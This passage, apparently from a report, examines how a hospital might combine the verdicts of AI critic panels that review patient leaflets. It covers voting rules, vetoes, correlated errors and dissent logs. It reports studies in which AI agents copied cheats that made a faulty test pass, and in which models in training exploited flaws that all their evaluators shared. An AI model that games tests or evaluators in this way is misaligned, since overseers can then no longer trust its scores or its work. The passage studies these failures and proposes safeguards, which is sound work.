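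Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

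When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected according to the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

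The label affected how often agents copied the same code. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but 68% did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did when the record had already labeled it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents that began with one cheat, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

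Vaid's agents were writing programs, and copying let them pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly. A critic that reads "this leaflet is safe" gains nothing by agreeing, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate how many critics would copy a wrong verdict. The reviewer in the experiment was nearly perfect, but the problem arose because the writers could still read what it had rejected. For the hospital, the closest parallel is a group of agents that write leaflets and learn from one another's drafts. If one finds wording that gets a bad leaflet past the critics, the others may adopt it.

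The experiments give a reason to worry about labels. If the label "accepted" can make a forbidden shortcut look permissible, "approved by the clinical critic" might make a privacy critic less careful. The hospital could test this by planting faults in leaflets and adding a false note of approval to half of them. Until it has the results, it should collect every critic's objections before showing any critic a verdict.

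### How this compares with human groups

AI critics behave in several ways like the human groups in earlier experiments. Juries usually reach the verdict that most jurors favored at the start, and the models in Hao and colleagues' test were similarly drawn to the initial majority view. People solving a hidden profile tend to mention facts that support their first preference, as the reasoning models did. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, the students' answers became more alike but the group's average did not improve, which is similar to what the urn model predicts for AI agents. AI reviewers of research papers also came to agree more during discussion, but their shared errors persisted.

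People seem to change their minds less when left alone. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment with general-knowledge questions, a second attempt without discussion hardly improved people's answers. But GPT-4o's accuracy on disputed questions rose by 5.3 percentage points when it reconsidered alone and by 9.0 when it also read the others' reasoning. Without the test of reconsidering alone, the whole 9-point gain would have been attributed to discussion.

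Discussion is also easier to replace with independent reviews when the critics are AIs. A hospital would struggle to find nine clinicians to read a leaflet separately, so it makes sense for three of them to discuss it. Nine independent AI reviews cost about the same as three rounds of discussion among three AI critics, and the reviewers can't sway each other. People also bring different knowledge to a meeting without anyone planning it, whereas AI critics that run on one model and read the same leaflet have no separate facts to share unless the hospital gives them some.

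## How the critics' verdicts should be combined

Whether or not the critics confer first, the hospital must combine their verdicts into one decision about the leaflet. The right rule depends on why they disagree. Suppose three critics score a draft 9, 9 and 3 out of 10. If all three are pharmacists scoring the accuracy of the dosing advice, at least one has made a mistake, and averaging the scores to 7 is a reasonable way to reduce its effect. If the 3 comes from the privacy officer, who has seen the word "depression" on the front page, all three may be right. Averaging then hides the privacy officer's objection, because three scores of 7 would give the same average.

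The hospital can tell these cases apart by asking what would settle the disagreement. The pharmacists can settle theirs by looking up the dose, but the clinician and the privacy officer could agree on exactly who will see the front page and still want different things.

The table applies six common rules to the scores 9, 9 and 3, with a pass mark of 6.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
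| Majority | Pass, by two to one | Takes no account of how serious an objection is |
| Average | Pass, with 7 | Mild approval from several critics can outweigh one grave objection |
| Median (the middle score) | Pass, with 9 | Gives the same result however low the lowest score is |
| Unanimous approval | Fail | One careless critic can block a good leaflet |
| Veto for one named critic | Fail if the privacy officer holds the veto, otherwise pass | Leaves the other critics' objections without force |
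| Final judge who reads the reports | Depends on the reasons given | Adds the judge's own errors |

Of the ways to combine verdicts, only a final judge can take the critics' reasons into account. In Sahu and colleagues' simulated conference, a metareviewer that checked the reviewers' claims did better than a majority vote, though its results were erratic. A final judge that runs on the same model as the critics may miss the same problems they did.

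### What a veto costs

Requiring unanimous approval gives every critic a veto. Suppose five critics make errors independently, and each catches 60% of bad leaflets and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. A bad leaflet gets through only if all five miss it, which has probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the panel catches 99%. But the panel also blocks 41% of good leaflets, because the probability that all five pass a good one is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

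Real critics share some errors, so the last two columns of the next table assume that all five critics give the same verdict on a random 40% of leaflets, as if one critic had voted five times, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two critics is then 0.4, close to the average that Kohli measured among AI judges.

| Flags needed to block | Bad leaflets caught, independent critics | Good leaflets blocked, independent critics | Bad leaflets caught, correlated critics | Good leaflets blocked, correlated critics |
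|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any critic can veto) | 99% | 41% | 83% | 29% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 79% | 9% |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 0.9% | 65% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 34% | under 0.1% | 44% | 4% |
| 5 | 8% | under 0.1% | 29% | 4% |

If every critic has a veto, correlation between their errors makes the panel block fewer good leaflets but also catch fewer bad ones. It misses 17% of the bad leaflets, whereas independent critics would miss 1%. The amount of overlap may also differ between the two kinds of error. If the critics share blind spots but raise false alarms independently, the panel misses the same 17% of bad leaflets and still blocks 41% of the good ones.

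False alarms matter more when bad leaflets are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 leaflets are bad. Five independent critics with a veto each would stop 49 or 50 of the bad leaflets and 389 good ones, so only about one in nine blocked leaflets would be bad. Requiring two flags would stop about 46 bad leaflets and 77 good ones.

The hospital also decides what a veto does. If a flag sends the leaflet to a pharmacist who needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 389 false alarms take about 13 hours. If a flag leaves the patient without a leaflet, they do far more harm. Ethics boards can take a gentler step and require changes to a study without refusing it. Limiting each veto to the critic's own field also helps. The privacy officer could then block a leaflet for revealing a diagnosis, but would have no more say than anyone else about its sentence length.

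### Unanimous juries and minority vetoes

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the unanimity rule on database queries written by AI. They had 15 open models turn 82 plain-language requests about an online shop into queries. The six best models then judged their own and one another's queries, 492 in total. Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible committee from these six, from single judges to the full group, and a committee accepted a query only if every member called it correct. To determine which queries were correct, they ran each one on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query.

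Single judges were unreliable. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Even the best accepted correct queries at a rate just under 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones. Requiring two or three judges to agree unanimously worked slightly better. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Results depended on which models were in the committee as well as how many. Some models judged their own queries well, but CodeLlama, one of the weaker models, could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones.

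The improvement from one judge to three seems small for a rule that requires unanimity. Three independent judges who each accepted 60% of the wrong queries would all accept the same wrong query only 22% of the time (0.6³). Ullah and Serwadda report that the best pairs and trios kept the rate below about 60%, which suggests that the judges often made the same mistakes. But most of the six models had answered almost every request correctly, so these rates are based on few wrong queries. The experiment also didn't include a majority vote, so it can't show whether unanimity was the better rule.

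*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared a majority vote with a veto. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a tendency the paper calls agreeableness bias.

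A majority vote hardly corrects a bias that most of the voters share. In Jain and colleagues' panel of 14 judges, it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. If 14 judges each independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly flagged 4% of the valid feedback, four or more would object to 48% of the invalid feedback and only 0.2% of the valid. The real panel caught less of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected more of the valid (4.5%), as one would expect from judges whose errors overlap. Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so another panel would need its own labels to set one.

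The judges also failed to give a usable verdict about 10% of the time. The majority rule counted missing verdicts against the feedback, and its estimate of the share of valid feedback from a model was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts reduced the maximum error to 4.8 points. The minority veto counted only explicit objections, so missing verdicts made little difference to it. A hospital should therefore decide in advance whether a missing verdict counts as approval, as an objection or as a reason to ask again.

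For estimating an overall pass rate, Jain and colleagues got better results by correcting for the judges' bias than by changing the voting rule. If a share g of the outputs is valid, a judge that passes a share a of valid outputs and catches a share b of invalid ones will pass

ga + (1 − g)(1 − b)

of the total. Suppose a leaflet judge with a = 0.96 and b = 0.25 passes 93% of leaflets. Solving 0.93 = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) gives g = 0.86, so about 14% of the leaflets are bad, twice as many as the judge rejected. With human labels for five models' feedback, a method based on this formula reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. It assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever model wrote the text, and it can't identify which leaflets are bad.

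### When majorities contradict each other

A majority vote can also produce an inconsistent result even when every critic is consistent. Suppose the hospital sends a leaflet only if it is accurate (everything it says is true) and safe (it leaves out no warning the patient needs).

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Both, so send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second critic | Yes | No | No |
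| Third critic | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most critics find the leaflet accurate and most find it safe, but only one in three finds it both. The hospital therefore sends the leaflet if it counts votes on each question, but not if it counts the critics' overall verdicts. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions.

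Having an AI panel score each criterion separately amounts to voting on the individual questions, though nobody may have noticed making that choice. This affects the kinds of mistake the panel makes. Suppose each of three critics independently answers each question correctly 70% of the time.

| The leaflet is really | Sent after votes on each question | Sent after votes on the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
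| Accurate and safe | 61% | 49% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

In the second row, a majority correctly calls the leaflet accurate with probability 0.784 and wrongly calls it safe with probability 0.216, so voting on each question approves it about 17% of the time (0.784 × 0.216). A single critic approves it overall with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so at least two of three do so about 11% of the time. Voting on each question approves more good leaflets than voting on the overall verdict, but also more bad ones.

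The hospital can often avoid the dilemma by asking the critics for their reasons. The second critic might call the leaflet unsafe because it has no warning about alcohol, and the third might call it inaccurate because of the rule on missed doses. A pharmacist can check both claims in a few minutes. If the warning is missing, the leaflet needs changing, even though two of the three critics called it safe.

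### Broken scores

A single broken score can also move an average a long way. Suppose two critics score a leaflet 8, while the third gives its reasons but omits the score, so the software records a 0. The average falls to 5.3. If the software instead reads a record number, 48,213, as the third score, the average rises to about 16,076. The median is 8 in both cases.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a leaflet deserves the score y, and critic i fails a share αᵢ of the time, giving an average score of μᵢ when it does. The average of N critics is then wrong by

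(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

in expectation. Nothing limits μᵢ, so even one critic that occasionally fails can make the error as large as you like. Adding critics that fail in the same way doesn't help either. If every critic records a 0 on 5% of occasions, a leaflet that deserves 8 loses 0.4 points on average, whether the panel has three members or three hundred.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the critics' scores. With one criterion and an odd number of critics, this is the ordinary median. With several criteria, it treats each critic's scores as a single point, which can reveal unusual combinations of scores. For example, on two scales from 0 to 5, a critic that gives 0 on one and 5 on the other may look unremarkable on each scale but be far from every other critic. Broken critics can move the geometric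 median only a limited distance, as long as they make up fewer than half of the panel.

To test the geometric median, Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the scores from panels of three open models. On one dataset, where scores ran from 0 to 4 and 40% were corrupted with wild values, the root-mean-square error was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. An error of 9.2 on that scale still makes the combined score useless. At that rate of corruption, at least two of the three scores are corrupted on about 35% of items (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), and a median is unreliable when most of its inputs are corrupted. Software that rejected scores outside the scale would also have caught most of the wild values.

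In the more realistic tests, the corrupted scores stayed within the scale. When 30% of the scores were random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks, the error was about 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median. When the broken scores were all zeros, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points on the panel Acharya and colleagues examined. With no deliberate corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the average's. When they added only unbiased noise, the average was slightly better.

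In ordinary use, the models gave unreadable answers on 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another, but the smallest model gave them on 33% of the items in the second dataset. The simplest remedy is to discard an unreadable answer and ask again.

Acharya and colleagues assume that each output has one true score, so a score far from the others is probably wrong. On a panel with stakeholder roles, the distant score may be the one that matters most. The median of 9, 9 and 3 is 9, which ignores the privacy officer's objection entirely, while the average of 7 at least reflects it. The hospital could combine scores in two stages. Three models could each answer the privacy question, and their median score would be the privacy verdict. Separate panels could produce the clinical and readability verdicts. Someone would then consider the three verdicts and decide, without averaging them.

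### Discounting critics that repeat each other

A median protects a panel from one bad critic but not from several that make the same mistake. Suppose critics A, B and C are each right 80% of the time about whether a leaflet is safe, and safe and unsafe leaflets are equally common. A says the leaflet is safe, and B and C say it is unsafe. If all three err independently, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is unsafe. If C always copies B, there are only two independent opinions and the odds are even. If C copies B and A is right 85% of the time instead of 80%, the leaflet is more likely safe than not, but anyone who counts B and C separately will put the odds at nearly 3 to 1 that it is unsafe.

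Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a way to discount such repetition. An Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets, gives each critic a number for its tendency to vote "yes" and each pair of critics a number for their tendency to vote "yes" together. Write Jᵢ = 1 if critic i votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". The logarithm of the odds that "yes" is correct then has the form

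b + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ cᵢₖJᵢJₖ,

where b is a starting value, aᵢ is the weight of critic i's vote, and cᵢₖ adjusts for critics i and k both voting "yes". In the simpler version of the method, critics copy each other to the same extent whatever the right answer is. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights allow for repetition.

In the fuller version, the pattern of agreement can be evidence. Suppose the critics split roughly evenly on sound leaflets but all vote together on faulty ones, sometimes for "safe" and sometimes for "unsafe". Each critic alone is no better than a coin toss, but a unanimous vote either way reveals a fault. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that in a case like this, a method that treats the critics as independent does no better than chance however many there are, while one that models their dependence becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

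The method doesn't need human labels. It starts with guesses at the right answers and uses them to estimate how reliable each critic is and how closely each pair of critics agrees. It then uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the process. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports the accuracy of a panel of ten judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Allowing for dependence |
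|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The figures in the last column are 7 to 10 percentage points higher than those for the weighted majority. This seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that stable weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors, and that a weighting based on correlations helped on one test but hurt on another. However, Kohli compared real panels with an imaginary panel of independent judges, while Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with other ways of counting the same votes. Kohli also didn't test an Ising model.

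The panels may also have differed. About half of the summaries were correct, so a simple majority that was right 56.1% of the time barely beat chance. Some of the judges were probably very poor at this task, which gives a good weighting more room to improve on the simple majority. Neither the paper nor the post compares the results with those of the best single judge, although in three of Kohli's four tests the best single judge beat every weighting.

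Methods of this kind also cannot determine from the critics' scores alone whether all the critics share a bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose every critic gives reassuring leaflets one point more than they deserve. The scores would be the same if reassuring leaflets really were one point better and the critics were right. Deciding between these explanations requires an outside check or an assumption about how the critics err. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method assumes that an Ising model describes the votes, and they used human labels only afterwards to see how well it had worked.

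The outside check must also be accurate. If the hospital measures the critics' errors against one pharmacist's scores, any mistake by the pharmacist will look like an error that all the critics share. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to calculate the critics' errors twice, against two pharmacists who scored the leaflets separately, and measure how the two sets of errors vary together. The pharmacists' mistakes then cancel on average, provided they are unrelated to each other and to the critics' errors. This might not hold for two pharmacists with the same training.

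Checking every leaflet this way would defeat the purpose of having AI critics. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a compromise for panels that judge factual claims without access to sources. It estimates when the judges are likely to have missed the same false claim, and has those "accept" verdicts checked against evidence. For the hospital, this might mean checking every leaflet that mentions a second medicine, even when the panel approved it unanimously.

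### Who chooses the roles and weights

Statistics can help to weight critics who answer the same question, but can't determine how much a patient's confusion should count against a privacy risk. Averaging the panel's scores weights each role by its number of critics, even if nobody intended that. With one critic in each of three roles, each role gets a third of the weight. Adding a second clinical critic to catch more errors raises the clinical share to a half and lowers the patient's to a quarter.

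Jury learning, Gordon and colleagues' method for predicting individual annotators' verdicts, lets the user decide how many seats each group should have on a jury. For each new example, the system repeatedly fills those seats with annotators from its dataset. It averages the predictions within each jury, takes the median across the juries, and shows the user how the jurors differed.

The number of seats each group gets can change the decision. Suppose the hospital rewrites a sentence if a jury of twelve rates its difficulty above 5 out of 10 on average, and the predicted scores are 8 from each patient and 2 from each clinician. The average is 3.5 with three patients and nine clinicians, so the sentence stays, but it rises to 6.5 with nine patients and three clinicians, so the hospital rewrites it. Stating the number of seats makes any dispute about them visible, and the hospital could invite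 a patients' group to help settle it. It could also try several reasonable juries and refer only the sentences whose result changes from one jury to another.

But jury learning still leaves the choice of jurors to whoever runs the system, and they may overlook a group. The dataset may contain no one who reads English poorly or looks after a relative on warfarin. The final average can also hide a small group's serious objection. If one juror in twelve has good reason to fear that a visitor will read the diagnosis, adding more seats for patients in general may not help. A limited veto protects that person better, together with a rule that the hospital never prints a diagnosis where visitors can see it unless the patient consents.

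### Keeping the dissent

Whatever rule the hospital uses, it can record the objections that were overruled. This takes almost no extra work, because AI critics already write out their reasons. The nurse can learn what to look for in a leaflet that passed from a note such as "the privacy critic objected to the diagnosis on the front page", but not from a score of "7 out of 10".

The hospital can also use a record of dissents to find out which critics to listen to. Suppose it sent 5,000 leaflets, including 200 that the privacy critic had objected to. Patients later made privacy complaints about 12 of those 200 (6%) and 24 of the other 4,800 (0.5%). The critic's objections predict complaints, so the hospital should give them more weight, even though the other critics usually outvote it. If the two rates had been similar, the hospital might have rewritten the critic's instructions instead.

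Publishing the dissents, with patients' details removed, would let outsiders check whether the hospital keeps overruling the same group. Courts similarly publish dissenting opinions alongside their judgments. But a log of overruled objections could also teach the models that write the leaflets which faults the panel will accept. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from a shared record even when a reviewer had rejected most of them.

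### When a model trains against the panel's score

So far the panel's verdicts have not changed the leaflets. If a developer uses the panel's score as a reward, the model that writes the leaflets can learn to exploit the panel's mistakes, which is another case of reward hacking. A fault that affects one leaflet in a thousand hardly changes an average score, but training can make it common.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a system writes K drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is likely to be a draft that the panel has overrated. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit for how much it will be overrated on average. Leaving aside any constant bias towards all the drafts, and assuming that very large errors are rare, the limit is

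σ√(2 ln K ÷ n),

where σ is the typical size of one critic's error and n is the panel's effective number of votes. The table gives the limit when σ is one point.

| Panel | Best of 100 drafts | Best of 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Five independent critics | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Five critics with a correlation of 0.4 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited critics with a correlation of 0.4 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

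With five correlated critics and 10,000 drafts, the limit is about the same as with one critic and 100 drafts. Extra critics help, but the errors they share remain, and a longer search finds more of them. Checking for disagreement doesn't reveal these errors, because the critics agree about a draft that exploits a fault they all have. The guarantee also holds only if the critics' errors are as small on the drafts found by the search as on ordinary drafts, and training tends to violate that condition.

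Developers first met this problem with reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score a model's outputs during its training. In 2023 Coste and colleagues argued that combining the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, was an effective remedy for reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random numbers that set their starting values and chose their training text. They then turned each into five reward models, again varying only the random numbers, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

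All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. But when one of them picked the best of many outputs, reward models built from a different original model scored its choice much lower, while those built from the same original model still overrated it. So ensembles built from five different original models worked better than ensembles built from a single one, and both worked better than one reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried taking the lowest score in the ensemble, which in effect gives every member a veto, and found it worse overall than the average, the median, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

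None of this ended reward hacking. Summaries were too short when models were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for summary quality, and assistants gave formulaic answers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these flaws, so combining the scores didn't remove them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble limits reward hacking when its members are unbiased, but notes that members built from the same base model may share mistakes that combining them does not remove. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using rewards from several AI evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently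 found kinds of wrong answer that all the evaluators scored highly.

A stakeholder panel adds a further risk, because a model rewarded on the average of the clinical, readability and privacy scores can gain by lowering one score to raise another by more. Suppose naming the diagnosis on the front page raises the clinical score by two points because the warning is clearer, and lowers the privacy score by one. Training will then push every leaflet towards naming the diagnosis, although nobody at the hospital decided that it should. The developer can prevent this by withholding the reward from any leaflet that fails the privacy check, but the model may then learn to exploit flaws in the check.

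The hospital therefore needs at least one reviewer whose scores are never used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues measured progress with a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same preference data as the others, so they also used a language model that wasn't. If the training panel's scores for new leaflets keep rising while the outside reviewer's scores level off or fall, the developer should stop training and have people read the leaflets. An outside AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the panel, so pharmacists and patients should read a random sample even while both scores are rising.
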